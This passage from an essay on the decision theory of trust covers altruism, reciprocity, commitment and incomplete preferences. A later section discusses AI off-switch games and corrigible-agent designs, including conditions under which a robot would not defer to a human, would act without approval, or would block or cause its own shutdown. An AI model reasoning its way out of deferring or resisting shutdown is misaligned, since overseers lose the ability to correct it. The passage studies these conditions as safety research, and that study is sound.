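Cooperating dominates once she gives his payoff more than two thirds of the weight she gives her own. With moderate concern for his payoff, she has no dominant option. Oddly, she then does best by cooperating if he defects and defecting if he cooperates, because she gives up less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator, and he gains more from it.

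A trustor may need less concern for the other party than this. In an example from Huang and colleagues, Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If she invests her money with him, he can turn their $15 into $40, then either share it equally or keep it all. Compared with withholding, investing leaves Alice $10 better off and Bob $15 better off if he shares. If he keeps everything, she is $10 worse off and he is $35 better off. If Alice values each dollar Bob gains at *a* dollars of her own, her gain from investing is 10 + 15*a* if he shares and −10 + 35*a* if he doesn't. Investing therefore strictly dominates withholding when *a* exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29).

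Because Alice cares about Bob, his gain makes up for her loss if he betrays her, but her concern doesn't make betrayal any less likely. Sharing moves $20 from Bob to Alice, so he will share only if he values her dollars more than his own. Alice may therefore have a sound dominance argument for investing and still expect to lose all her money. If she resents ending up poorer than her partner, as the trustees in Stringhi's experiment seem to have done, Bob's $40 counts against investing and betrayal becomes even worse for her.

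More altruism is not always better, because pure altruists, who give no weight to their own interests, can face a dilemma of their own (Parfit 1984, *Reasons and Persons*). Suppose each of two people can give the other a benefit of 1 by losing 3 herself. Giving is the dominant choice for a pure altruist, because it helps the other person whatever that person does. But if both give, each ends up 2 worse off than if neither had. Two people who gave equal weight to everyone, including themselves, would not give and so would avoid this loss. Parfit calls such concern for others sufficient altruism, with equal concern for everyone as its limit.

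Parfit also distinguishes between changing what people are disposed to do and changing what is good for them. If someone becomes more altruistic, helping may no longer make her worse off. Or she may help even though it still makes her worse off. In the second case, her altruism solves the practical problem, but the original table of what is good for each person is still a prisoner's dilemma.

### Giving priority to particular people

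An unselfish agent can still face a prisoner's dilemma if each party cares about different people. Parfit describes two parents who can't communicate. Each can save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater one. If the lesser harm counts as 2 and the greater as 3, the harm to one parent's child is as follows:

| | Other parent saves their own child | Other parent saves this parent's child |
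|---|---|---|
| **Save own child** | −3 | 0 |
| **Save the other's child** | −5 | −2 |

Saving one's own child is better by 2 in both columns. But if both parents do this, both children suffer the greater harm, when both could have suffered only the lesser one. Parfit points out that the problem comes from giving priority to someone, whether or not that person is oneself. Two prisoners' lawyers who each put their own client first face the same dilemma as their clients. With these figures, saving the other parent's child dominates only for a parent who gives that child's welfare more than two thirds of the weight they give their own child's.

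The dilemma can arise even if each parent wants to be the one who benefits their child. In another of Parfit's cases, each parent can either enable themselves to give their own child something or enable the other parent to give their child somewhat more. If both put their own aim first, each can give their child less than if they had helped each other.

Parfit thinks that dilemmas between only two people are rare, because one person's choice usually affects what the other does later. The independence condition is easier to meet in a large group, where one person's conduct seldom affects what most of the others do. He gives the example of poor fishermen trying to feed their children from a declining stock. Suppose there are 100 fishermen, and when one restricts his catch, his own children lose 2 units of benefit and every family's children, including his own, gain 0.05. Restricting his catch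 leaves his own children 1.95 units worse off whatever the others do, yet each family's children are 3 units better off if everyone restricts than if nobody does. Restricting becomes dominant for a fisherman who gives the children of each other family more than about 0.39 times the weight he gives his own.

Parfit would change what people think they ought to do, without requiring them to care about all children. He proposes that when giving priority to one's own children is worse for everyone's children, each parent ought to contribute if they believe that enough others will. The threshold is the smallest number of contributors at which their children do better than if nobody had contributed, which is 41 with the figures above. This is not a dominance argument, because a parent following the principle needs some evidence about what the others will do.

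Even once 41 people have joined, contributors need a moral reason to contribute as well as love for their own children. The scheme then benefits each contributor's children, but Parfit argues that they would do better still if he alone stopped contributing.

Parfit accepts that people should not always be willing to act on the revised principle. In one extreme case, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both love their children too much to let one of their own die, they save two children instead of six. He still thinks it better on the whole that parents have such love, and notes that parents who have it can still contribute to most public goods. He sees less excuse for governments, which ought to be able to stop prioritizing their own citizens when this would be better for all their citizens.

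### Counting the act of trusting as a goal

An agent may also value cooperating for its own sake. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (Edalat and Hossein Ghorban, 2018) represents this with a *double game*, in which a player makes one choice that counts in two games. The first game is about material gain, and the second rewards socially approved conduct. A player's utility is (1 − θ) times the material payoff plus θ times the social payoff, where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how prosocial the player is.

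In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the social game rewards a player for cooperating whatever the other player does. If the reward is 2.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and the material payoffs are the usual ones, cooperating gains 4.5θ − 2 against a cooperator and 3.5θ − 1 against a defector. Cooperating therefore strictly dominates defecting if θ is above four ninths. Edalat and Hossein Ghorban instead have a player cooperate with probability θ, which can't be optimal for a player with a strictly dominant option. If θ is 0.7, for instance, the player should always cooperate.

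Their model of trust uses a version of the investor's game in which an experimenter triples whatever the sender gives the receiver. The sender's social payoff equals the amount she sends. If she sends y and gets x back, her utility is

(1 − θ)(x − y) + θy.

If the receiver returns nothing, this comes to (2θ − 1)y, which is positive when θ is above one half, so sending any positive amount strictly dominates sending nothing. Sending everything need not dominate sending half, because the receiver might return more if the sender sent less.

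Edalat and Hossein Ghorban work through a case in which the sender's θ is only 1/4. The receiver is either selfish and returns nothing, or prosocial enough to return everything. Sending y costs her y/2 if he is selfish and gains her 7y/4 if he is prosocial, so she should send money if the chance of a prosocial receiver is above 2/9. The paper puts this threshold at 7/9, but under its own payoffs 7/9 is the highest chance of a *selfish* receiver that she should accept.

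People trust each other more in these experiments than selfish players would. Edalat and Hossein Ghorban cite an analysis of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, in which senders on average sent some money and receivers returned some. A social payoff could explain this, but so could an expectation of getting the money back. The social payoff explanation also risks being circular, because anyone can make an act dominant by adding a goal that the act achieves and giving it enough weight. The weight needs evidence from some other choice. For example, a sender in this model would need a θ of at least one half to give money to a receiver who couldn't return any, so offering the sender that choice would be a fair test.

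### Reciprocity

So far, the weights have stayed the same whatever the other party does. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, argues that most altruism depends on how others behave. People give up money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, and do both more readily when it costs them less. In most one-off experiments on contributing to a public good, people give between 40 and 60 per cent of what would be best for the group, but they are much less willing to contribute if they think others aren't doing their share.

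People also punish unkindness in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The second person often rejects an unfair offer, even though accepting would earn them more. Rabin expects that most people would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar, but that the vast majority would accept $1 million out of $10 million.

In the terms used here, a reciprocator's concern for another person is a context-dependent goal. Its weight is positive if the other person is kind and negative if he is unkind. Rabin's model multiplies the kindness a player believes she is receiving by the kindness she shows, and adds the result to her material payoff. (It also adds a term that her own choice doesn't affect.) On his measure of kindness, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma scores +½ and defecting −½. If the material payoffs are 5X, 3X, X and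 0, where X represents the size of the stakes, a player's gains from cooperating are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Material payoff** | −2X | −X |
| **Fairness** | +½ | −½ |
| **Total** | ½ − 2X | −½ − X |

If X is below one quarter, she should cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, which makes the game a stag hunt. If X is above one quarter, defecting dominates, as it does when the payoffs are only material. Baumann and Baumann (2025) start from that material version of the same dilemma when they revisit Rabin's model. Cooperating never dominates at any stakes. A reciprocator is therefore a good partner for someone who also wants to cooperate, but has no dominance argument for trusting a stranger. By contrast, moderate altruism with a fixed weight led a player to cooperate only with defectors.

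In some games, reciprocity also requires a finer list of states. Rabin describes two people who want to go out together, but one prefers opera and the other prefers boxing. If they go to different events, neither gets anything. Suppose the opera lover believes his companion will choose boxing. If he thinks she expects him there too, her choice helps them both, so he should go to boxing. If he thinks she expects him to choose opera, he will conclude that she is giving up her own evening to spoil his, and may be angry enough to go to the opera alone.

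He therefore strictly prefers boxing in one case and opera in the other, although his companion does the same thing in both. No single pair of payoffs in the boxing column could produce both preferences, so the column has to be split by what he thinks she expects. The same can be true of a trustor who would accept an honest failure but wants to punish a deliberate betrayal. The weight she gives to the trustee's welfare then depends on why he didn't pay, so "the trustee doesn't pay" is too coarse a state.

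### Commitment

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that goals and weights could represent every reason people have for cooperating. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone acts from sympathy if another person's suffering makes her own life worse and she helps for that reason. She acts from commitment if she helps because she thinks it right, even though another choice would leave her better off.

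Sen later separated three assumptions that economists often run together: that a person's welfare depends only on her own life, that her only goal is her own welfare, and that she always chooses in pursuit of her own goals. Sympathy is an exception to the first. The weighted test doesn't need the first two. Alice might invest because Bob's gain would please her, or because she wants him to do well even if it brings her no pleasure, and in either case she can give his gain a weight. But if she sometimes chooses without pursuing any of her own goals, adding another goal to the table won't represent those choices.

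The prisoner's dilemma shows why Sen thought this mattered. Suppose the payoffs already include everything the two players care about, so defecting dominates by their true preferences. If both follow a moral rule and choose as if they had more cooperative preferences, each gets 3 instead of 1. Peacock notes in *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a study of Sen, that Sen stressed that players who both act on such a rule do better *by their true preferences*. This gives two people a good reason to want a shared rule, but it doesn't make cooperating dominant for either of them, since each would still get more by breaking the rule, and a player who follows it alone gets 0.

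Critics find it hard to understand how someone could act on no goal of her own. They say even a completely selfless person has to adopt another's goal before she can act on it. One reply on Sen's behalf is that some goals belong to people jointly and can't be broken down into a goal for each person. Two people carrying a piano might each act on *our* goal of getting it upstairs. A table with separate payoffs for each of them would then leave out that joint goal.

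Pettit suggests a more modest interpretation in *Construing Sen on Commitment*. He thinks Sen assumed that, in the ordinary model where people act on their beliefs and desires, they can reason only from standing goals that form an integrated system. If so, what Sen called commitment may just be forming a new goal, perhaps for a single occasion, that puts another person's good first. Suppose a woman has no general wish to help her neighbour, but decides to put him first on the day he moves house. From a table of her standing goals, we would wrongly predict that she will stay at home. Adding the new goal for that day, with its own weight, would correct the prediction, but the same weight would be wrong the following week.

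## When the goals cannot be weighed

An agent needs an exact exchange rate between her goals to add them up, and she may not have one. The smallholder who can let a driver sell her crop cares about her income and about feeding people, but she may have no exact figure for how much income would make up for a neighbour's missed meals. She can still compare some outcomes, since more money and more food is better than less of both. But if one outcome brings more money and the other more food, she may prefer neither, without thinking them equally good.

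Decision theorists call such preferences *incomplete*. They differ from a tie, where adding £1 to one outcome would make it the better of the two. If the smallholder can't compare the outcomes, adding £1 to one will usually leave her just as undecided.

### A range of weights

A set of *admissible weights*, the weights that the agent accepts as reasonable, can represent incomplete preferences. She prefers one outcome to another only if it has the higher total under every weight in the set. With a single admissible weight, her preferences are complete. The wider the range, the fewer outcomes she can compare.

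This suggests a cautious version of the dominance test, in which she is required to trust only if trusting dominates under every admissible weight. Trusting the driver gained the smallholder 3 on one goal and lost her 1 on the other, for a total of 4w − 1 if he sold the crop and 3 − 4w if he gave it away, where w is the weight on income. The result now depends on how wide the range of weights is:

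| Admissible weights on income | Gain if he sells the crop | Gain if he gives it away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3 to 0.7** | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Trusting dominates |
| **0.1 to 0.9** | −0.6 to 2.6 | −0.6 to 2.6 | Neither option dominates |

She only has to check the two ends of the range, because each total rises or falls steadily with w. With the narrower range, she can trust the driver without deciding exactly how much income matters. With the wider range, the arguments for trusting and for withholding both fail, and the cautious rule permits either.

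Insurance can still make trusting dominant if the payment is large enough at the least favourable weight. The insured trustor who had to share a secret needed a payment of more than 8 when money and secrecy had equal weight. A payment above 8 is therefore enough if her admissible weights on money run from 0.5 to 0.9, but no payment is enough if they extend down to zero.

An agent who has an exchange rate between her goals but isn't sure what it is can assign probabilities to the possible weights and use the average. If the smallholder's average weight on income were 0.5, she would trust the driver. An agent with incomplete preferences can't do this, because there is no correct weight for her to be unsure about.

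With more than two options, the agent also needs a rule for what she may choose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes two. Under the first, she may choose any option that no alternative beats on every goal. Under the second, she may choose only an option that is best on at least one goal. The first rule allows lending a friend half the money he needs, which was second best for both friendship and thrift. The second forbids it, which seems a mistake for such a good compromise. The second rule would allow it if the agent also counted weighted sums of her goals as goals.

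### A bonus that comes with an unknown good

Incomplete preferences can also make an option look better overall even when it isn't better in any state. Caspar Hare raised this problem in *Take the Sugar* (2010). In a version about trust, a woman has time to carry one of two sealed crates out of a flooding house. Her neighbour packed her mother's letters in one and her violin in the other, then marked the crate he thought she should save and put £10 of hers in it. She doesn't know whether the marked crate holds the letters or the violin, and thinks both equally likely.

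| | Letters in the marked crate | Violin in the marked crate |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust the mark** | Letters and £10 | Violin and £10 |
| **Take the other crate** | Violin | Letters |

She can't rank the letters against the violin, and adding £10 to either one doesn't make it better than the other. So trusting the mark isn't better in either column. But trusting the mark gives her an even chance of the letters or the violin, plus £10 for sure, while the other crate gives her the same chance without the £10.

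Suppose saving the letters is worth 10w, saving the violin is worth 10(1 − w), and the £10 adds 0.1, where the admissible values of the weight w run from 0.4 to 0.6. In each column, the advantage of trusting ranges from −1.9 to 2.1, depending on w. But its average across the columns is 0.1 for every w.

On the view Hare calls *prospectism*, she should compare the crates' overall prospects. She ought then to trust the mark, because the £10 is a reason to take that crate and she knows of no reason to favour the other. On the opposing view, *deferentialism*, she should defer to the preferences she would have if she knew all the facts. She knows that if she looked inside the crates, she would not prefer the marked one, whatever she found, so deferentialists think she may take either.

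These views can't conflict if preferences are complete. If trusting isn't better in any column, withholding must be at least as good in every column, so trusting can't be better overall. With incomplete preferences, "not better" no longer implies "at most as good", so this reasoning fails. Savage's sure-thing principle doesn't settle the dispute either. His businessman would prefer to buy the property whichever candidate won the election, whereas the woman would have no preference no matter what she learned.

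Hare favours taking the bonus, but even if he is right, his argument depends on the probabilities, so it is not a dominance argument for trust. With the figures above, trusting has the higher average under every admissible weight only if the chance that the letters are in the marked crate is between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent. If the woman thought it 60 per cent likely, different admissible weights would favour different crates. So the bonus helps her only if she already has a fairly exact estimate of what her neighbour did.

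### Negative dominance

Harvey Lederman proposed a more general restriction, *negative dominance*, in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). Under this principle, an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The two outcomes can occur in different states.

The principle allows the woman to prefer the marked crate, because the letters with £10 are better than the letters alone. Blocking that preference requires a stricter rule that compares outcomes only within a column.

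Negative dominance applies to the smallholder when her weights run from 0.1 to 0.9. If she withholds the crop, her outcome is the same whatever the driver would have done. Neither outcome of trusting him is better than that, because each is worse on one goal, and some admissible weight makes that loss outweigh the gain on the other. She should therefore not prefer to trust him. But if she thinks the driver is equally likely to sell the crop or give it away, trusting him gains her an average of 1 on income and 1 on feeding people, so it has the higher expected total under every weight.

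An agent who goes by expected totals must reject negative dominance here. In her defence, the gamble is favourable for each of her goals and is the better choice under every weight she accepts. But the smallholder knows she will end up with an outcome she doesn't prefer to the one she gave up, so it is hard to see what she would gain by choosing the gamble.

Lederman proves that the conflict is general. When preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, negative dominance conflicts with *independence*, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, she also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical. Lederman gives a consistent theory that keeps negative dominance and drops independence, so neither position is incoherent.

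The case for trusting the driver holds over a much wider range of probabilities than the case for the marked crate. It holds under all the smallholder's weights as long as the chance that he sells the crop is between about 19 and 81 per cent. A rough estimate of that chance is therefore enough if she accepts expected totals, but if she accepts negative dominance, she will not prefer trusting him whatever her estimate.

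### When both parties have several goals

When both parties have goals they can't weigh against each other, each outcome gives each party a list of numbers, one for every goal, which game theorists call a *vector payoff*. In *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (1959), Lloyd Shapley showed that when one player's gain on any goal is the other's loss, one can find the equilibria by giving each player a set of weights and solving the resulting ordinary game.

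Sophie Bade extended this approach in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (2005). She defined an outcome as an equilibrium if neither player can get something they prefer by changing only their own choice. She proved that the equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences are exactly the equilibria of the games one can derive by completing those preferences. If suitable numbers represent each player's goals, one can derive those games by giving the goals different weights.

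The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how much this can leave open. Suppose each player cares about the other's payoff, but can't say exactly how much. Since cooperating is worthwhile above a weight of 2/3 against a cooperator and 1/4 against a defector, the equilibria depend on the range of admissible weights:

| Weight on the other's payoff, relative to one's own | Equilibria in which neither player randomises |
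|---|---|
| **0 to 1** | All four combinations |
| **0.3 to 0.8** | All except mutual defection |
| **0.7 to 1** | Mutual cooperation only |

With the widest range, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the theory doesn't predict which will happen. An equilibrium is also weaker here than in an ordinary game. A player who cooperates has no reason to switch to defecting, but she may have no reason to keep cooperating either.

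Iterated elimination becomes harder for the same reason. The Victim could rely on the Hero's help if the Hero gave their shared goal more than two thirds of the weight and his own safety the rest. If the Hero's admissible weights on the shared goal run from 0.7 to 0.9, the Victim can still eliminate the column in which the Hero stays away. If they run from 0.5 to 0.9, staying away is not dominated under some of them, so the Victim has to keep that column.

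### Ranking the goals instead

An agent that cannot weigh its goals against each other can still rank them. Under *lexical priority*, a lower-ranked goal counts only when the options are tied on every higher-ranked goal, just as a dictionary uses the second letter to order words only when their first letters match.

For the trustor with insurance and a secret, whether trusting dominates depends on which goal takes priority. Trusting gains her money whatever the trustee does, but she loses the secret if he betrays her. If money comes first, trusting strictly dominates, regardless of the secret.

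If secrecy comes first, neither option dominates. Trusting him is better if he honours the trust, since her secret is safe either way and trusting gets her more money, but it is worse if he betrays her. If she trusts him, any chance of betrayal lowers her expected score for secrecy, and money can't make up for that. She should therefore withhold if she judges that the chance is above zero, even if it is one in a billion, and she doesn't have to estimate it more precisely.

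No ordinary weight has this effect. Even with weights of 0.01 on money and 0.99 on secrecy, she should still trust him if the chance of betrayal is below about 1.5 per cent.

Some would take this as an objection to ranking secrecy first, because nobody can live without running small risks. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the example of a robot that ranks not killing people above every other instruction. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to take the car to fetch a coffee. ("Non-Archimedean" in the title refers to goals so important that no amount of a lesser goal can outweigh them.)

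The problem gets worse if every option carries some risk to the first goal. Suppose the trustor's secret has a 2 per cent chance of leaking if she keeps it in her desk and a 1.9 per cent chance if she shares it. If she ranks secrecy first, she should share it, even if this costs her all her money. Exact ties on the first goal become rare, so the lower goal hardly ever affects her choice.

She could avoid this by ignoring risks below some threshold, but small risks add up. If she ignored any risk below 1 per cent, she could share 100 secrets, each with a 0.9 per cent chance of leaking. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one leak would be about 60 per cent.

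Designers may, however, rank a goal first because they want the machine never to trade it for progress on other goals. Benavoli and colleagues want a machine to obey an instruction to shut down however many tasks it could finish by disobeying. They argue that lexical priority suits this goal better than it suits "do not kill", because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences. For example, an aircraft's autopilot can safely shut down if a qualified pilot is there to take over.

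Ranking therefore works best for a goal that the agent can be sure of meeting by its own choice. If withholding keeps the secret completely safe, a trustor who has sworn never to risk it may reasonably refuse any offer. But if she has already told a colleague the same secret to save an hour's work, she doesn't rank secrecy first, and she should go back to looking for a weight.

### Deferring to someone with several goals

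The case for deferring to a better-informed party assumed that she had a single goal or could combine her goals in a fixed way. Benavoli and colleagues examine what happens when she can't. Both their papers treat the off-switch game as a *signalling game*, in which one player's message gives the other information. The human first tells the robot which options she prefers in various choices, and the robot uses her answers to estimate her utilities. It then carries out a new action, leaves things as they are, or defers to her.

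For a human with one goal, Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusions as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including that a robot that is certain of what a person wants has no reason to defer to her if she makes mistakes. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. When the robot kept only its single best estimate of the human's utilities, it never deferred. With each of three methods that tracked uncertainty, it sometimes deferred, at similar rates.

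If the robot's designers force a human with several goals to choose between options she can't compare, they create a new problem. Developers often train language models on choices like this, by asking people which of two answers is better without letting them say that neither is. Benavoli and colleagues assume that such a person settles each choice by picking how much weight to give each goal, and that the weights vary a little from one occasion to the next. Suppose her weight on the first goal averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a new option gains her 3 on one goal and loses her 2 on the other, she will choose it about 84 per cent of the time. If it gains her 3 on one and 2 on the other, she will practically always choose it.

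The robot sees the human as having a single goal and making mistakes, especially when her actual goals conflict. If it is also certain of its estimate of that single goal, it will conclude that it shouldn't defer to her. But her choices in these conflicts aren't mistakes, because she has no preference between the options, which the robot misreads as an unreliable preference.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options aren't comparable, and giving the robot a separate payoff for each of the person's goals. They prove that no alternative dominates deferring to a rational human, whether or not the robot is uncertain about her utilities. In their model, the human approves the new action only if it is better than the existing situation, and otherwise keeps things as they are.

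Both papers acknowledge a serious restriction on this result. It covers only cases in which one option is better than the other, and the robot remains undecided when the options aren't comparable. The smallholder's figures show why this matters. Suppose a robot's action would gain a person 3 on one goal and lose her 1 on the other, and the robot thinks either goal is equally likely to be the one that gains. If she approves only improvements on both goals, she will refuse in either case, so deferring gains her nothing, whereas acting without asking gains her an average of 1 on each goal.

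Acting then dominates deferring when the two are compared by expected payoffs, even though the person is rational and knows more than the robot. Under the principle of negative dominance, however, the robot has no reason to prefer acting, because neither possible outcome is better for the person than the existing situation. Whether a machine should defer to someone with incomplete preferences therefore depends partly on how to choose between gambles when preferences are incomplete, which is still unsettled.

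The person could also change her rule and approve any action that gains her more on one goal than it loses her on the other. She would then accept in both cases, and deferring would be as good as acting. But she would be weighting the goals equally, which she said she couldn't do.

These results also depend on two other assumptions. Sending messages must not reduce utility, because even a small loss would give a robot that is certain of the human's utilities a reason not to consult her. The human and the robot must also hold the same beliefs about the world. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail without shared beliefs, as they do in the game that Garber and colleagues studied.

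### Ranked objectives for machines that accept correction

A designer could make deferring one of the machine's goals and rank that goal above the task, rather than rely on the machine to judge that deferring is worthwhile.

Benavoli and colleagues first consider adding a large bonus for obeying the shutdown instruction. The machine must get the bonus for shutting down if the human has asked it to, and for staying on if she hasn't. They call this utility context-dependent, but the goal of obeying is a standing goal in the sense used here, since it matters equally in both situations. A machine that learns from examples that don't record what the human had asked for will learn whichever preference was more common, and may then block or cause its own shutdown regardless of her instructions.

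A fixed bonus can also be too small. Suppose disobeying would gain the machine up to 10 on each task it could then finish. A bonus of 25 outweighs two tasks but not three. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but then all obedient actions would have infinite value, and the machine couldn't choose between them. Lexical priority solves both problems, because the machine obeys first and then compares obedient actions by how well they serve the task. The proof assumes that people may make mistakes about the task but not about the shutdown instruction. Benavoli and colleagues leave how to build such a machine to future work.

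Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a more detailed design. A *corrigible* agent is one that accepts correction, including being switched off. Nayebi gives the machine five objectives, in this order:

1. **Deference:** it scores +1 for waiting for the human's approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch:** it loses points for changing the chance that the off switch will work.
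3. **Truthfulness:** it scores +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** it loses points for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. **The task:** it scores according to how useful its work is, within fixed limits.

The utility that Nayebi calls lexicographic is actually a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and any lasting side effect lowers the score on the fourth objective by at least 0.1. Weights of 46, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy the conditions. Waiting beats acting by 2 × 46, or 92, on the first objective. Acting can beat waiting by at most 23 + 44 + 21 + 2, or 90, on the other four combined, so the machine always waits.

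This works only because the task score is bounded. If it could range from −50 to 50, the task alone could outweigh deference, and the weights would have to change. An agent with a lexical ranking wouldn't need such bounds. But a weighted sum is easier to use with ordinary training and planning methods, and it avoids the problem of ties. A tiny difference in one objective needn't decide the agent's choice, because the weights determine how large a difference matters.

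For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy under these weights is to wait, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid lasting side effects, and then to do the task as well as possible. Nayebi also proves that if a machine has learned the objectives imperfectly, the probability of a failure is at most the error times a constant that depends on the safety margins. With the weights above, the constant is about 10, so an error of 0.01 could cause failure in up to 10 per cent of cases. Nearly all of the constant comes from the narrow margin between side effects and the task, which a designer could widen by raising the first four weights.

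The guarantee for longer periods applies only to a machine that values a reward one step away at less than about 11 per cent of the same reward now. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total score possible in one step and γ is the discount factor, the number by which the machine multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The margin for side effects is always less than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the three weights above it are larger. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below 1/9. Nayebi suggests larger gaps between the weights for machines with a higher γ, but larger gaps also raise M, so they don't remove this limit.

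Nayebi proves that a machine can be corrigible and still do harm on average, or benefit the human without being corrigible. To guarantee a benefit in a single decision, the human must stop every action she has reason to expect will be worse than shutting down, and shutting down must not itself be harmful on average. A machine that defers to a careless human can therefore satisfy all the objectives and still produce a bad outcome.

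Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the machine's objectives. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified machine will ever misbehave, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will eventually stop. It is feasible, however, to check a machine's conduct over a limited number of steps.

The first objective makes waiting valuable in itself, so Nayebi's machine would wait for even the toddler on the way to preschool to decide, though it would learn almost nothing from the decision. Because the designer secured deference by changing the machine's goals, the machine's willingness to defer is no evidence that its overseer deserves its trust.

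## When different goals control different choices

An agent that weighs or ranks its goals considers all of them in every decision. If an agent instead makes some decisions by one goal and others by another, it can have a sound dominance argument for each choice and still do worse on every goal than it could have.

In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991), the philosopher Gregory Kavka questioned the common assumption that people's choices reflect their values. He argued that a person with conflicting desires can face a prisoner's dilemma within himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a hungry man who can buy chocolate gelato, orange sherbet, a granola bar or nothing. His health-conscious side, "Arnold", ranks the granola bar first, followed by sherbet, nothing and gelato. His taste-conscious side, "Eppie", ranks gelato first,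 followed by sherbet, nothing and the granola bar. Each side can insist on its favourite or accept a compromise. The man buys sherbet if both accept and nothing if both insist. If only one insists, that side gets its favourite.

Insisting strictly dominates for Arnold. If Eppie accepts a compromise, insisting brings the granola bar instead of sherbet. If Eppie insists, it brings nothing instead of gelato, which Arnold considers worse. The same reasoning applies to Eppie, so both insist. The man gets nothing even though both sides prefer sherbet, so anyone who inferred his values from his choice would get them wrong.

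### Two decisions about one partner

The same thing can happen when two goals each settle one decision about a partner. Suppose a woman hires a builder who will do honest work on any terms, and she cares about money and privacy. On Monday she decides whether to pay him in advance. This would cost her interest on a loan, but he could buy all his materials at once and spend far fewer days in her house. On Friday she decides whether to give him a key. He would then come and go while she was out, but he could fit the work around other jobs and would charge much less. In this table of invented figures, the first number in each cell is her score for money and the second is her score for privacy:

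| | Give him a key | Keep the key |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay in advance** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Pay on completion** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

On Monday she considers only money. Paying on completion scores 5 rather than 3 if she will give him a key, and 1 rather than 0 if she won't. On Friday she considers only privacy. Keeping the key scores 5 rather than 3 if she has paid in advance, and 1 rather than 0 if she hasn't. Withholding trust is strictly dominant each time, so she does it twice and scores 1 on each goal. Trusting him both times would have given her 3 on each.

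The dilemma depends on her making two separate decisions. If the builder had offered a single contract covering both the payment and the key, which she could only accept or refuse, refusing would score 1 on each goal and accepting would score 3 on each. Refusing would then be dominated whichever goal she considered, so her goals would not conflict.

It also depends on her considering only one goal at a time. If she weights money by w and privacy by 1 − w in both decisions, paying in advance is better by 3 − 5w if she gives him a key and by 4 − 5w if she doesn't. Giving him a key is better by 5w − 2 if she has paid in advance and by 5w − 1 if she hasn't. Trusting him therefore strictly dominates in both decisions if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range she may withhold trust in one decision, but never in both.

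So an inner prisoner's dilemma arises only if an agent's goals depend on context, or if it acts as if they did. The woman may care about privacy all the time but think only about money when she sees an invoice. An organisation can have the same problem if its finance department decides about payments and its security department decides about keys.

It is less clear that desires within one person behave like players in a game. Kavka offered this as a possible account of inner conflict, but people may often resolve such conflicts by weighing their desires instead. Moreh (1993) commented on the argument, and Kavka defended it in *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated* (1993).

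If desires do behave like players, they may also learn to cooperate. Peterson (2015), in *The inner struggle*, starts from Plato's example of a thirsty man who wants to drink but also feels an urge not to, and treats the man's decision as the outcome of a game between two "subagents". If the same subagents meet in successive decisions, the game is repeated, and cooperation can be an equilibrium. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both subagents can use the strategy from Skyrms's repeated game, cooperating until the other defects. Neither then gains by defecting first if the chance of another round is at least one half. But as in Skyrms's game, they may also get stuck in constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this picture is suggestive for companies and governments, whose internal conflicts are often visible to the public.

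### Choosing a whole plan

One reply to Kavka is that a unified agent compares whole plans instead of separate acts. On Monday the woman has four plans, and trusting the builder twice is better on both goals than withholding trust twice. On this view, her mistake is to treat Friday's decision as if someone else would make it.

But a plan helps her only if she later carries it out. Suppose she pays in advance on Monday, intending to hand over a key on Friday. On Friday she thinks only about privacy, and she keeps the key because that scores 5, while handing it over scores 3. Her score for money then falls to 0. If she foresees this on Monday while thinking only about money, she will pay on completion, since 1 is better than 0, and she will be back to 1 on each goal. The plan to trust him twice works only if she still considers both goals on Friday, or if something else holds her to it.

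### Trusting, withdrawing and ending up worse off

An agent with incomplete preferences can have a similar problem even if she considers all her goals every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. Broome assumes that neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and that they aren't equally good. Abraham may therefore reasonably set out for the mountain, and at its foot he may reasonably turn back. But turning back there is worse than never having set out, because setting out damaged Isaac's trust in him.

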